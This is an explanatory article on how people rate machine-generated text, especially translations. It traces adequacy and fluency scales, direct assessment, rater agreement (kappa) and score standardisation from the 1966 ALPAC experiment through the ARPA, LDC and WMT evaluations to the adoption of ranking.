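# Human ratings of generated text: direct assessment and separate adequacy and fluency scales

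## What a rating task asks, and how its answers are judged

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what a translation system, summariser or chatbot has written. Researchers use the judgments to rank systems and to test automatic metrics, which are programs that score text without a human reader. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where two designs are common. In one, raters give separate scores for adequacy (how much of the original meaning the output conveys) and fluency (how grammatical and natural it is). In the other, direct assessment, they give each output a single score from 0 to 100, usually for adequacy alone. WMT, a yearly campaign in which research groups submit translation systems for comparison, has used both at different times. The survey page *Manual Metrics* still lists what to ask human judges as an open research question.

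### Judging the text, or what people do with it

An evaluation is intrinsic if someone judges the text itself, and extrinsic if the researcher measures the text's effect on something outside it, such as how well a reader carries out a task. *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) defines the terms this way, and *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) keeps the definitions in a questionnaire for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation.

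In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an intrinsic and an extrinsic measure on the same sentences. They recruited visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed the answers of 452 of them. The visitors' task was to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to a lost item. They read each of her messages in Spanish and in English translation, marked the translation as correct, unclear or problematic (the intrinsic measure), and then picked which of two pictures showed the place she meant (the extrinsic measure).

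Ratings are much more common than this second kind of test. In *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers have tested text generation systems since 1990, Reiter (2026) finds very little work on real-world impact. To show what evaluation can miss without it, Reiter cites a 2026 medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which language models handled health queries well when the researchers gave them the scenario directly, but much worse when ordinary people had to explain it. Reading comprehension is a cheaper extrinsic test. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has people answer questions from the translated passage, and the translation is good enough if it keeps the information they need.

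### Five choices inside one task

A label such as "fluency rating" or "direct assessment" bundles together decisions that a researcher can make separately. Five of them matter here.

The attribute is what the rater judges, and it can determine which of two translations rates higher, as two of the museum translations show. The Spanish message "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" means that the writer stepped on letters and signs in many languages. It was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which is passable English but has the wrong meaning. A reader who trusts it will pick the picture of sticky notes on a wall instead of the picture of a floor with writing on it. Another message, about looking at a stringed instrument in a display case, was translated as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", which is clumsy but still lets the reader find the picture of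 a shop window full of instruments. The first translation is more fluent, but the second is more adequate.

The bristle sentence is not purely a fluency error, since "bristle" is a wrong word as well as an odd one. Xiao and colleagues still class it as a fluency error, and as one without impact, meaning that it does not mislead the reader about which picture to choose. A clearer (invented) example is "On letters and signs of many languages have I stepped", which is awkward but keeps all of the meaning.

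A scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Belz and colleagues found one paper that used "fluency" to mean whether a poem is grammatical, and another that used it to mean whether a question follows the grammar and "accords with the correct logic". By their classification, the second use combines three separate qualities in one score. They also cite their own survey of 468 human evaluations, in which about two thirds of the reports left out the question raters answered and over half didn't define the attribute. The attributes researchers choose to measure also change over time. Reiter observes that text from language models is now almost always fluent, so researchers ask less about readability and more about accuracy, omissions and fit to the context.

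The response scale is a separate decision. Raters can choose one of five points or drag a slider, and the wording can ask for a level ("How fluent is this text?") or for agreement with a statement ("This text is fluent"). Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, preferred agreement because positive and negative descriptive labels may not be true opposites, and a supposedly neutral label can carry its own meaning. They also suspected that coarse scales make raters inconsistent, because someone whose opinion falls between two points has to pick one and may pick the other next time.

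Raters can judge one system's output at a time, which is an absolute task, or compare the outputs of several systems, which is a relative task. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) used both kinds of task. Readers rated book excerpts on five-point scales, including one for smoothness of reading, and later said which of two versions of the same passage they preferred. A preference alone does not show whether both versions were good or both were bad.

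What the rater sees beside the output also matters. A rater who sees the source text needs to know both languages. A rater who sees a reference translation, a human translation used as the standard of meaning, can judge adequacy knowing only the target language, but may be biased towards outputs that happen to resemble the reference. A rater who sees neither can judge only fluency, and Graham and colleagues count freedom from reference bias as an advantage of fluency ratings.

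The last of the five choices is who rates. Campaigns have used crowd workers, researchers and professional translators. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) cites several studies in which linguists and crowd workers scored differently, partly because linguists notice more. In the museum, visitors who knew no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, which English speakers had caught when Xiao and colleagues checked their materials. But the checkers were asked about the English and the visitors about the translation, so both the raters and the question had changed.

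The entries below describe three real tasks in terms of these choices. The WMT entry is for the crowd version of the 2018 campaign, and its wording comes from *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024).

| Task | Attribute | Scale | Judgment | Seen beside the output | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Fluency | Five points, or a 0 to 100 slider | Absolute | Nothing | Crowd workers |
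| WMT 2018, in Knowles and Lo | Adequacy | 0 to 100 slider | Absolute | Reference translation | Crowd workers |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether the translation seems right | Three options | Absolute | Spanish source | Museum visitors |

Direct assessment asks raters for absolute judgments on a set scale, with some checks on each rater's care, but leaves open which attribute they judge. Adequacy and fluency are attributes that can be rated on different scales, so researchers have often combined the two designs. Graham and colleagues first tried their slider on fluency. WMT collected direct assessments of both attributes in 2016, and *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* notes that the systems ranked differently on the two. In *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a project on translating medical speech, evaluators directly scored adequacy, fluency and comprehensibility,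 each from 0 to 10.

Old five-point adequacy and fluency scores differ from a modern 0 to 100 adequacy score in both the number of questions and the fineness of the scale. If a study compares them and finds the newer scores more consistent, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible.

### Agreement and chance

Once the scores are in, researchers usually check whether raters agree. They give the same outputs to two raters, or to one rater twice, and count the matches. Some matches would turn up even if both people clicked at random, and the statistic kappa corrects for those. With P(a) for the observed share of matches and P(e) for the share expected by chance,

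κ = (P(a) − P(e)) / (1 − P(e))

Suppose two raters score 100 outputs on a five-point scale and match on 50. If they would match on 20 by chance, kappa is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The raters achieved a bit over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The 0.20 assumes that people clicking at random would use all five points equally often, but real raters favour some points over others. If both raters put 60% of their scores on 4 and 10% on each of the other points, chance agreement is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, and the same 50 matches give a kappa of 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. If chance agreement were 0.50, kappa would be zero. Two published kappas are therefore comparable only if both research teams calculated chance agreement in the same way.

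Measured agreement also depends on the number of categories. Graham and colleagues divided one set of slider scores for fluency into five, four and then two bins. Pairs of different raters matched on 29.5%, 38.1% and 66.5% of items, and kappa was 0.119, 0.174 and 0.331. Those figures imply chance levels of one in five, one in four and one in two. This form of kappa counts only exact matches, so a 4 against a 5 is as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

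### Putting raters on one scale

Some disagreement is only a matter of strictness. The common remedy is the standardised score, or z-score, which expresses each rating as a distance from that rater's own average. If x is the rating, μ the rater's mean and σ the rater's standard deviation (the typical spread of their scores),

z = (x − μ) / σ

A lenient rater whose scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 gives an output a score of 80. A harsh rater whose scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 gives an output a score of 60. The z-scores are (80 − 70) / 10 = 1 and (60 − 40) / 20 = 1. They are equal despite the 20-point gap between the raw scores because each score is one standard deviation above its rater's mean.

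That is right if the gap came from the raters. But suppose the two raters are equally strict, and one happened to receive outputs from good systems and the other from poor ones. Then the means of 70 and 40 reflect real quality, and so does the difference between 80 and 60. Standardising still gives both outputs +1, which removes the quality difference the evaluation was meant to measure. An evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone which situation has occurred.

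Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives a small example of the problem. A raw score of 50 becomes 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, +0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100, so an output can gain from being batched with lower-scoring outputs.

Knowles then tested whether this happens in practice. If standardising removed only differences between raters, deleting one system from the data would leave the others in the same order. Knowles deleted the lowest-ranked system from each of 46 WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020 and recomputed the scores. The order of the remaining systems changed in 4 of the 21 rankings where raters had scored isolated sentences, and in 18 of the 25 where they had scored sentences in document order. Whole documents take up more of a batch, so a batch often can't include every system, and raters end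 up scoring different mixtures of systems. Many of the changes were just swaps between two close systems, but the difference between the two set-ups is hard to explain as noise.

Having raters score the same items makes it possible to tell strict raters from those who were given worse items. At WMT 2022, raters in six language pairs scored a common set of up to 100 segments (here, sentences) in addition to their other work, and Knowles and Lo analysed the results. On identical English–Japanese items, one rater never gave a score below 52, while most others gave some scores under 25. Standardising corrects for this difference, but it cannot change the shape of a rater's score distribution, and some distributions were unusual. For example, one rater gave nearly every item a score close to 100, 67 or 33, near labelled marks on the slider.

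Another rater used only scores from 83 to 87. The standard deviation of those 100 scores is about 0.8, so standardising on them turns a one-point difference on the slider into roughly 1.3 standard deviations. The rater probably didn't mean to express such a large difference, since Graham and colleagues report that one point on their own slider is only about six pixels wide.

Having every rater score the same items also costs money. All 17 English–Japanese raters scored the same 100 items and then a median of 800 more segments each, so the shared items took up a noticeable part of the budget.

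Standardising scores is still normal practice. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports both raw and standardised means, and the two rank the systems differently. Standardising also doesn't reliably raise agreement between raters. When Graham and colleagues applied it without excluding any rater, kappa rose from 0.331 to 0.510 with two bins but fell from 0.174 to 0.140 with four. They advised caution in reading agreement figures for standardised scores.

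### Reliability and validity

Everything since the kappa formula has been about reliability, the degree to which a procedure gives the same answer when repeated with the same rater, a different rater or a new sample of texts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) extends the idea to whole rankings, and its stated aim is stability rather than accuracy against an assumed truth. Validity is whether the procedure measures what the researcher wanted to know.

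Agreement cannot establish validity, because raters can agree perfectly on the answer to an unhelpful question. If a hundred English speakers were asked whether "Write letters and signs of many languages" is grammatical, kappa might be very high, but none of them would have noticed that the intended message was about a floor.

The rating task with the highest agreement, as measured by kappa, can be one that hides errors. Knowles and Lo describe a 2021 experiment by Castilho in which raters agreed most when they scored sentences in random order, less when they scored them within their document, and least when they scored whole documents. Castilho suspected that the high agreement on isolated sentences was not strictly a good thing, since raters without context may let ambiguous translations pass. A study of English–Russian subtitles by Voita and colleagues, which Knowles and Lo also cite,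 offers some support for this. In 7% of all pairs of consecutive sentences, both sentences had passed as good alone, but the translation was bad when the two were viewed together.

Graham and colleagues give a validity argument for asking two questions instead of one. They treat translation quality as a hypothetical construct, something like a psychological trait that nobody observes directly. Psychologists consider a scale with more items more valid than one with fewer, so rating fluency and adequacy should be more valid than giving a single score. The argument depends on the two items measuring different things, and they may not. Belz and colleagues list studies in which scores for seemingly unrelated criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlate at 0.93 to 0.99, even where the researchers had collected them separately to keep them apart. Systems that write well may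 also preserve meaning, or raters may form one impression and report it twice, and a correlation between system averages is consistent with both explanations.

Still, ratings of the attributes sometimes diverge, as they did at WMT in 2016. Belz and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of computer-written weather forecasts in which automatic metrics correlated highly with ratings of fluency but not at all with ratings of accuracy.

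Evidence from outside the ratings is a better test of validity, and the museum experiment provides a little. Most of the visitors (353 of 452) knew some Spanish. As a group, they noticed the clumsy but harmless translations and missed the misleading ones. The misleading translations made them pick the wrong picture more often, with no significant drop in their confidence. A panel of such raters might well agree, but a developer following its scores would still fix harmless errors like "bristle instrument" before misleading ones. Xiao and colleagues warn against generalising too far from a low-stakes game with two pictures per message, and the high-proficiency group that did catch both kinds of error had only 36 people.

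## Separate scales for meaning and language, 1966 to 2006

The museum visitors noticed clumsy translations but missed misleading ones, which is a good reason not to rely on a reader's general impression of quality. Evaluators in the 1960s had the same worry. Because how smoothly a translation reads doesn't show whether it is complete and accurate, they asked raters one question about meaning and another about language. This assumes that raters can judge the two separately, and over the next forty years evaluators varied widely in how carefully they helped raters do so.

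### Intelligibility and fidelity in the ALPAC report

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. An appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports an experiment on measuring the quality of human and machine translations of scientific texts. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) considered earlier methods too laborious, arbitrary or unreliable to become standard.

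Carroll wanted ratings of two characteristics, intelligibility and fidelity to the original, which could in principle vary independently. For intelligibility, raters read a translated sentence on its own and rated it from 1 to 9. For fidelity, they got what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original and rated how informative the original was by comparison. A high score on this scale means low fidelity, because the raters learned a lot from the original that they hadn't learned from the translation. The table gives both scales in shortened form.

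| Point | Intelligibility of the translation | Informativeness of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Perfectly clear, with no faults of style | Completely changes or reverses the meaning |
| 8 | Clear apart from small, easily corrected slips | Changes the reader's impression greatly, without reversing it |
| 7 | Generally clear, but wording poorer than at 8 | Between 6 and 8 |
| 6 | General idea clear almost at once, but poor wording gets in the way | Adds a good deal and puts the reader on the right track |
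| 5 | General idea clear only after considerable study | Between 4 and 6 |
| 4 | More unintelligible than intelligible, with a vague idea showing through | Adds something about sentence structure, may correct small misunderstandings |
| 3 | Reads like nonsense, but study allows a guess at the idea | Corrects a word or two and shifts the meaning slightly |
| 2 | Almost hopeless, though not complete nonsense | Adds no meaning, but makes the reader more confident |
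| 1 | Hopeless, however long one studies it | Adds nothing |
| 0 | (not used) | Contains less than the translation |

Carroll made the scales by sorting about 200 translated sentences into nine piles, with what felt like equal steps between them, and writing a description of each pile. In a longer journal version of the paper, which has the same title, Carroll concedes that the intelligibility scale mixes several qualities. Sentences near the top differ mostly in style and word choice, while those lower down differ mostly in sentence structure.

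The test sentences came from six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines. Of the 36 raters, 18 were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, and 18 were expert readers of Russian. After an hour's practice, each rater scored 144 sentences in random order over three sessions, and never saw two translations of the same sentence. In each session the rater scored 48 sentences for intelligibility with a stopwatch running, then scored the same 48 for informativeness, with the Russian original below each translation. The students saw a careful English translation instead of the Russian. Carroll had meant to use the published human translation, but found possibly misleading passages in it and commissioned a new one from two Harvard Slavists.

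When Carroll averaged the ratings for each translation, the two scales had an almost perfect inverse relationship. The more intelligible a translation was, the less the students learned from the original, and the two averages added up to roughly 10. The students gave the human translations mean intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73.

Individual sentences could have totals far from that one. The published human translation included "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", but the Russian meant that by no means every machine may be called one. The students rated this sentence 8.33 for intelligibility and the correct version 5.67 for informativeness, a total of 14. One of the machines produced a question about "a right to call the given mechanism by an automatic device". The students rated it only 5.33 for intelligibility,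 but they learned nothing from the correct version and rated that 1.00 for informativeness, a total of 6.33. The data therefore included both readable but inaccurate translations and awkward but accurate ones, and Carroll explained the averages by saying that these opposite deviations cancelled out.

Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would be enough for practical purposes. They were also more consistent than informativeness ratings. The estimated error variance, which reflects disagreement between raters, was 1.41 for the students' intelligibility ratings and 3.08 for their informativeness ratings. Carroll still thought it was desirable to collect both, in case a particular translator or program was especially prone to unfaithful translations.

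The near-perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on six translations, three of them far better than the others, and almost any sensible measure would separate those two groups. Even reading time did, since machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human-translated ones. The informativeness rating also depends on intelligibility by design, because a reader who can't make sense of a translation will learn a lot from the original, however faithful the translation is. Each rater also scored a sentence on both scales in the same sitting.

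### Adequacy, fluency and comprehension in the ARPA evaluations

In the early 1990s the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, also known as DARPA) funded three translation projects. IBM's Candide was a statistical system for French, Pangloss was a knowledge-based system for Spanish built by a group of American universities, and Dragon Systems' Lingstat combined statistics and linguistics to translate Japanese. According to the survey page *Evaluation Campaigns*, ARPA organised the first evaluation campaign to include both statistical and rule-based systems.

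The adequacy and fluency scales grew out of a failed attempt to grade machine translation by a standard meant for human translators. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes a "quality panel" of professional translators who applied a modified US government grading scheme in 1992. The organisers had trouble finding enough experts who could spare a week, and the experts struggled to agree. Machines also made so many errors, and such odd ones, that the organisers had to change the scheme's grading limits and so lost the advantage of using an outside standard. They replaced the panel with two simpler tasks that needed only literate English speakers.

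For adequacy, the organisers divided a professional translation into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence and each a grammatical unit. The rater looked for the information in each fragment somewhere in the machine's output and judged on a five-point scale how far it was there. The size of the fragments mattered because long ones might have favoured linguistic systems and short ones statistical systems. The score for a passage was

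adequacy = sum of (judgment − 1) / 4 over all fragments, divided by the number of fragments

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose (an invented case) that the professional translation reads "The minister resigned / on Tuesday / after the vote", and a rater gives the three fragments 3, 5 and 5. The adequacy score is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.83.

For fluency, the same raters read the output without the professional translation and judged whether each sentence was well formed and read like good English in its context. The formula was the same, with sentences in place of fragments.

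The third part was a comprehension test with six multiple-choice questions per passage. In 1992 the organisers had tried to use such a test to compare systems for different languages. Professionals translated English newspaper articles into each foreign language, and the machines translated them back. But nobody could tell whether a wrong answer was due to the machine's translation or the professional's, so later tests started from texts originally written in the foreign language. White and colleagues later called this part "informativeness". A high score is good here, unlike in Carroll's experiment.

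In January 1994, 30 raters each worked through a book of translations in one day and made an average of 769 judgments. The best French system and the best Spanish system each came first on all three measures. Among the three automatic systems for Japanese, however, Lingstat had the best comprehension score (0.509) but the worst scores for fluency (0.114) and adequacy (0.147). Readers could apparently answer questions from a text even when they rated its pieces as very poor, so a comprehension test can add information that the other two measures miss.

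Lingstat's lead may be partly due to chance, though. Each system's comprehension score came from only 120 answers, and Lingstat had about 61 right, compared with 46 for Systran, the lowest-scoring system. The comprehension test also separated the systems poorly. White and colleagues measured this by dividing the variance between the systems' average scores by the average variance within each system's scores. For the research systems' output, the ratio was 0.756 for comprehension, 4.892 for adequacy and 7.466 for fluency.

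The January raters had seen the same passages in all three parts, always in the order comprehension, fluency, adequacy. Someone who remembered giving a text low marks for fluency might give it low marks for adequacy too, a bias known as a halo effect. For the August 1994 evaluation, the organisers gave each rater different texts in each part and varied the order of the parts. They also increased the number of source texts from 20 to 100 per language, which produced five times as many judgments per system.

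### The Linguistic Data Consortium's five points

The labels that most later researchers used come from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a data organisation at the University of Pennsylvania. It rated translations for a DARPA programme on Arabic and Chinese and for the yearly evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Corpus Support for Machine Translation at LDC*, Ma and Cieri (2006) trace LDC's rating specifications to DARPA's 1993 specifications.

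| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Raters saw a segment of the translation alone and scored its fluency. They then saw the reference, which a bilingual linguist had judged the best of several human translations, and scored adequacy before moving on to the next segment of the story. The instructions defined a fluent segment as one that is grammatical and correctly spelled, uses terms, titles and names in the usual way, is intuitively acceptable, and makes sense to a native speaker. If a translation still contained foreign words, raters could give it anything from 1 to 4 for adequacy, depending on how much those words mattered. The LDC timed the raters and encouraged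 them to work as quickly as they comfortably could. At least two people scored each segment.

The raters were typically college students with limited training for the task, according to the slides *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics* (Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, 2007). They earned about $11 an hour and spent about one minute per segment on fluency and two on adequacy. At that pace, dropping the fluency question would cut rating time by a third.

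This procedure was simpler than ARPA's and gave raters less support. They judged the meaning of a whole segment at once, whereas ARPA's raters had checked it piece by piece. Hiding the reference kept it from influencing the fluency score, but the same person scored the segment's adequacy straight afterwards, so the halo effect that ARPA had tried to prevent in August 1994 was possible again. The fluency score also depended partly on meaning, since a translation that made no sense could hardly count as fluent. Cieri and colleagues' criteria for adequacy say that a translation should not invent information, but raters were asked only how much of the reference's meaning had survived, so a translation that kept everything and added a false detail could still earn "All".

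### The first WMT manual evaluation

WMT first used human ratings in 2006, when 14 teams submitted systems translating between English and French, German or Spanish. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports that the organisers had no money for raters, so participants and other volunteers contributed about 180 hours. The organisers asked each participant to judge 200 to 300 sentences, excluding output from their own institution.

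The raters used the LDC's labels, with no further instructions. For each test sentence, they saw the outputs of five randomly chosen systems on one screen and scored each output for adequacy and fluency. The ten judgments took about two minutes in total, compared with the LDC's three minutes for a single segment. Koehn and Monz mention that another campaign, the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation, collected fluency scores first, with the source sentence hidden. WMT did not collect the two scores separately.

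Almost all the raters said they found it hard to apply either scale consistently. Koehn and Monz write that it is very hard to keep a consistent sense of what an adequacy score of 3 means, even within one language pair. A score of 3 was labelled "Much Meaning" and a score of 4 "Most Meaning", and the screen gave raters no definition of the boundary between them.

An example from slides by Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, shows the difficulty. The reference describes two countries as "a laboratory needed for the internal working of the EU". One system produced "The two countries are rather a laboratory for the internal workings of the EU", which reads well but omits "needed". A rater could decide that this keeps most of the meaning or only much of it, depending on how important they think the word is. Another system produced "a necessary laboratory the internal operation of the EU",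 which keeps the idea of need but drops a preposition. A rater could reasonably treat that as only a fluency error, or also lower the adequacy score because the link between the two phrases is missing.

Some raters suggested splitting adequacy into two questions: whether the translation covers all the source words, and whether it has the same meaning, including connotations. They also found long sentences almost impossible to judge and complained of faulty references, which one rater estimated affected as many as 10% of the test sentences.

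Raters' average scores ranged from 2.33 to 3.67 for fluency and from 2.56 to 4.13 for adequacy. To correct for this, Koehn and Monz subtracted from each score the rater's average for the five outputs on the screen. If a rater gives three outputs of one sentence 5, 4 and 3, and three outputs of another 4, 3 and 2, both sets become +1, 0 and −1. This removes differences in strictness, but also any information about whether one sentence's translations were better than the other's. Koehn and Monz thought the scores contained little of that information anyway, because raters tended to use the points to rank the outputs in front of them. Almost all the raters said they would rather rank translations in future.

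The two scales gave similar results. Fluency scores separated 50% of system pairs with statistical confidence, and adequacy scores separated 51%. The University of Valencia's system had the lowest average on both scales in all ten rankings it appeared in. Ranks in the middle of the tables differed more between the scales. On English–German political commentary, NTT's system was sixth of seven for adequacy and third for fluency, but the margins of error overlap, so this difference could easily be chance.

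### Whether raters can keep the two apart

The organisers of the next WMT evaluation suspected that people have a hard time separating fluency from adequacy in practice. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) trace the separate scales to the idea that awkward wording can still carry the full meaning of the original. They took the high correlation between raters' fluency and adequacy scores as a sign that the distinction might be false. Agreement between raters was also low on both scales in 2007. They blamed this partly on a lack of guidance, since nobody had told raters how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next.

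Carroll's automaton sentences show that the distinction is real, at least for some translations. His raters, who had long written descriptions for most points of the scale and made separate passes through the sentences, noticed it too. It is less clear whether volunteers giving ten scores in two minutes would notice it, and a high correlation between the scores doesn't show whether they did. ARPA's August 1994 design, which used different texts for each question, was better suited to finding out, but neither the LDC nor WMT kept it.

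## The 2007 agreement test and the move to ranking, 2007 to 2016

Most of the volunteers who scored translations for WMT in 2006 said they would rather rank them. In 2007 the organisers had people both score and rank translations, and measured how consistent the answers were. They concluded that ranking should replace adequacy and fluency scores, and WMT relied on ranking for the next nine years. Their figures favour ranking, but by less than they first appear to.

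### One group of judges, three tasks

More than 100 people took part, 75 of them for at least an hour. Most were participants or other volunteers, and a few were paid. In 330 hours they made over 81,000 judgments of systems translating between English and Czech, French, German or Spanish. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave them three tasks in random order:

- **Scoring.** Judges gave each output an adequacy score and a fluency score, using the Linguistic Data Consortium's five-point labels.
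- **Sentence ranking.** Judges put the outputs in order from best to worst, with ties allowed.
- **Constituent ranking.** Judges ranked only the translations of one highlighted phrase, 4 to 15 words long in the source. Software located the phrase in each output, and the instructions warned that the highlighting could be a few words off.

In all three tasks, judges saw up to five outputs on a screen along with the source sentence and a reference translation. Each judge saw 10% of the items twice, which showed how consistent that judge was. Another 40% came from a pool shared by all judges, which showed how well they agreed with each other.

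| Task | Kappa between judges | Kappa for the same judge, repeated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds per sentence, for both scores |
| Adequacy score | 0.226 | 0.468 | (included above) |
| Sentence ranking | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds per sentence |
| Constituent ranking | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds per phrase |

The tasks that people did most consistently were also the quickest, so the organisers recommended ranking for future evaluations. A year later, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) reported in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* that WMT had dropped the separate adequacy and fluency scores because they were slow and unreliable.

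### How much of the advantage came from ranking

The kappas for scores and rankings measure different kinds of agreement. Two judges agree on a score only if they choose the same point on a five-point scale. They agree on a ranking if they choose the same one of three answers about a pair of outputs: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Suppose one judge scores two outputs 4 and 3, and another scores them 3 and 2. They disagree on both scores but agree about which output is better.

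Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore converted the scores into rankings and recalculated kappa. Agreement between judges rose to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy. Sentence ranking's lead over adequacy shrank from 0.147 to 0.066, so more than half of it had come from the way agreement was counted. Its lead over fluency shrank less, from 0.123 to 0.092. When judges repeated their own work, conversion raised the kappa for adequacy to 0.544 but left fluency almost unchanged at 0.535.

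Ranking still had higher agreement each time, but the agreement wasn't high. The organisers called 0.373 moderate, although it is only "fair" on the scale they cite, as is the agreement for the converted scores.

The constituent figures are weak evidence about ranking itself, because the judges read short phrases instead of whole sentences. In 2008 the organisers asked judges to say, yes or no, whether the translation of such a phrase was acceptable. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2016) report in *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* that agreement on this absolute judgment was very high, and they think the shortness of the phrases was part of the reason. Absolute judgments can evidently be consistent if the text is short and the question simple.

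The timings aren't directly comparable either. At 26 seconds per sentence, scoring five outputs took 130 seconds and produced ten scores, which give 20 pairwise comparisons, ten on adequacy and ten on fluency. Ranking five outputs took 100 seconds and produced ten comparisons. The organisers didn't time adequacy scoring on its own, which would have been a fairer comparison with ranking.

The way individual judges used the scales was a better argument for ranking. Bojar and colleagues recalled in 2016 that the distributions of judges' scores had very different shapes, often skewed in different directions, so there was no clear way to combine them. Ranking avoids this problem because it uses only the order. But the experiment shows only that five bare labels worked badly, not how well judges would have done with detailed descriptions like Carroll's.

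Ye, Zhou and Lin (2007), in *Sentence Level Machine Translation Evaluation as a Ranking Problem*, reached the same conclusion from older Chinese–English data. They reported negative kappas for both fluency and adequacy, meaning that judges agreed less often than chance would predict. They then checked whether the judges' scores at least put pairs of translations in the same order. Two judges agreed on the order, or on a tie, for 45.3% of pairs, and three judges did so for 23.4%.

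These percentages include agreement by chance, so they look more impressive beside a negative kappa than they are. If all three answers were equally likely, two people clicking at random would agree on 33.3% of pairs and three people on 11.1%. Ye and colleagues also report higher figures of 92.6% and 87.0%, counting judges as consistent unless one prefers the first translation and another prefers the second. By that standard, random clicking would score 77.8% with two judges and 55.6% with three. The judges agreed on how to order translations more often than chance would predict, but their agreement was still far from complete.

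### Were adequacy and fluency the same thing?

The organisers also doubted that adequacy and fluency were distinct, because scores on the two scales were highly correlated. They compared the order of the systems on each scale in 12 combinations of language pair and text type. The correlations ranged from 0.714 to 1.000, where 1 means an identical order.

Each of those correlations was calculated from only five to eight systems, and often one of them was much worse than the rest. A system entered by Saarland University, for example, came last on both scales in nine of the ten combinations it appeared in, which alone raises the correlation. Yet after the organisers had adjusted for differences between judges, its fluency score was higher than its adequacy score in all ten. The judges may have noticed that its output read better than it conveyed the meaning, but a correlation between rank orders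 doesn't measure that difference.

The same judge also gave both scores to each output on the same screen, so part of the correlation may come from the halo effect that ARPA had tried to prevent.

Correlations across individual sentences are more informative than correlations across a handful of systems. Ye and colleagues report a sentence-level correlation of 0.67 between their adequacy and fluency scores. Squaring that gives 0.45, so each score accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, given how poorly the judges agreed, but 0.67 is well below what one would expect if the two scales measured the same thing.

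Adequacy and fluency are different qualities, but they depend on each other, so their scores are also likely to move together even when judges keep the two questions apart. Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, point out that readers can't get much meaning from a badly garbled sentence, so they give it a low adequacy score too. A small mistake in word order or a word ending can also change the meaning, so a translation that conveys everything usually has to be close to fluent.

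Some errors are hard to score even on the adequacy scale alone. Denkowski and Lavie ask whether a long translated sentence that is correct except for a missing "not" has kept "most" of the meaning or "none" of it. In response to such problems, the yearly evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology dropped fluency and widened the adequacy scale from five points to seven, but unlike WMT, they kept absolute scores.

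WMT instructed judges only to rank translations from best to worst, without mentioning adequacy or fluency, so each judge had to decide how much an error of meaning mattered compared with an error of grammar. In the 2007 tables, the order of systems from sentence ranking is closer to the fluency order than to the adequacy order in nine of the 12 combinations, and closer to the adequacy order in two. This is weak evidence because there were so few systems, but it suggests that judges may have given more weight to fluency than to adequacy when ranking.

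### From five translations to a league table

*Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) illustrates a judge's answer with an invented example, in which the French sentence is "Il ne va pas" ("He does not go").

| Rank | Translation |
|---|---|
| 1 | He does not go. |
| 2 (tie) | He goes not. |
| 2 (tie) | He did not go. |
| 4 | He go not. |
| 5 | He not go. |

Five translations form ten pairs, so this one screen yields ten pairwise comparisons: nine preferences and a tie. Collecting them this way takes less work than showing a judge ten separate pairs. The tie is between "He goes not", which keeps the meaning in odd English, and "He did not go", which is good English in the wrong tense. Separate adequacy and fluency scores would record that difference, but the ranking does not.

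Most language pairs had more than five systems, so the software chose five at random for each screen. By 2011, when ranking was the only task, one language pair had 22 systems. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2011), in *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, describe how the organisers turned the comparisons into a score for each system:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

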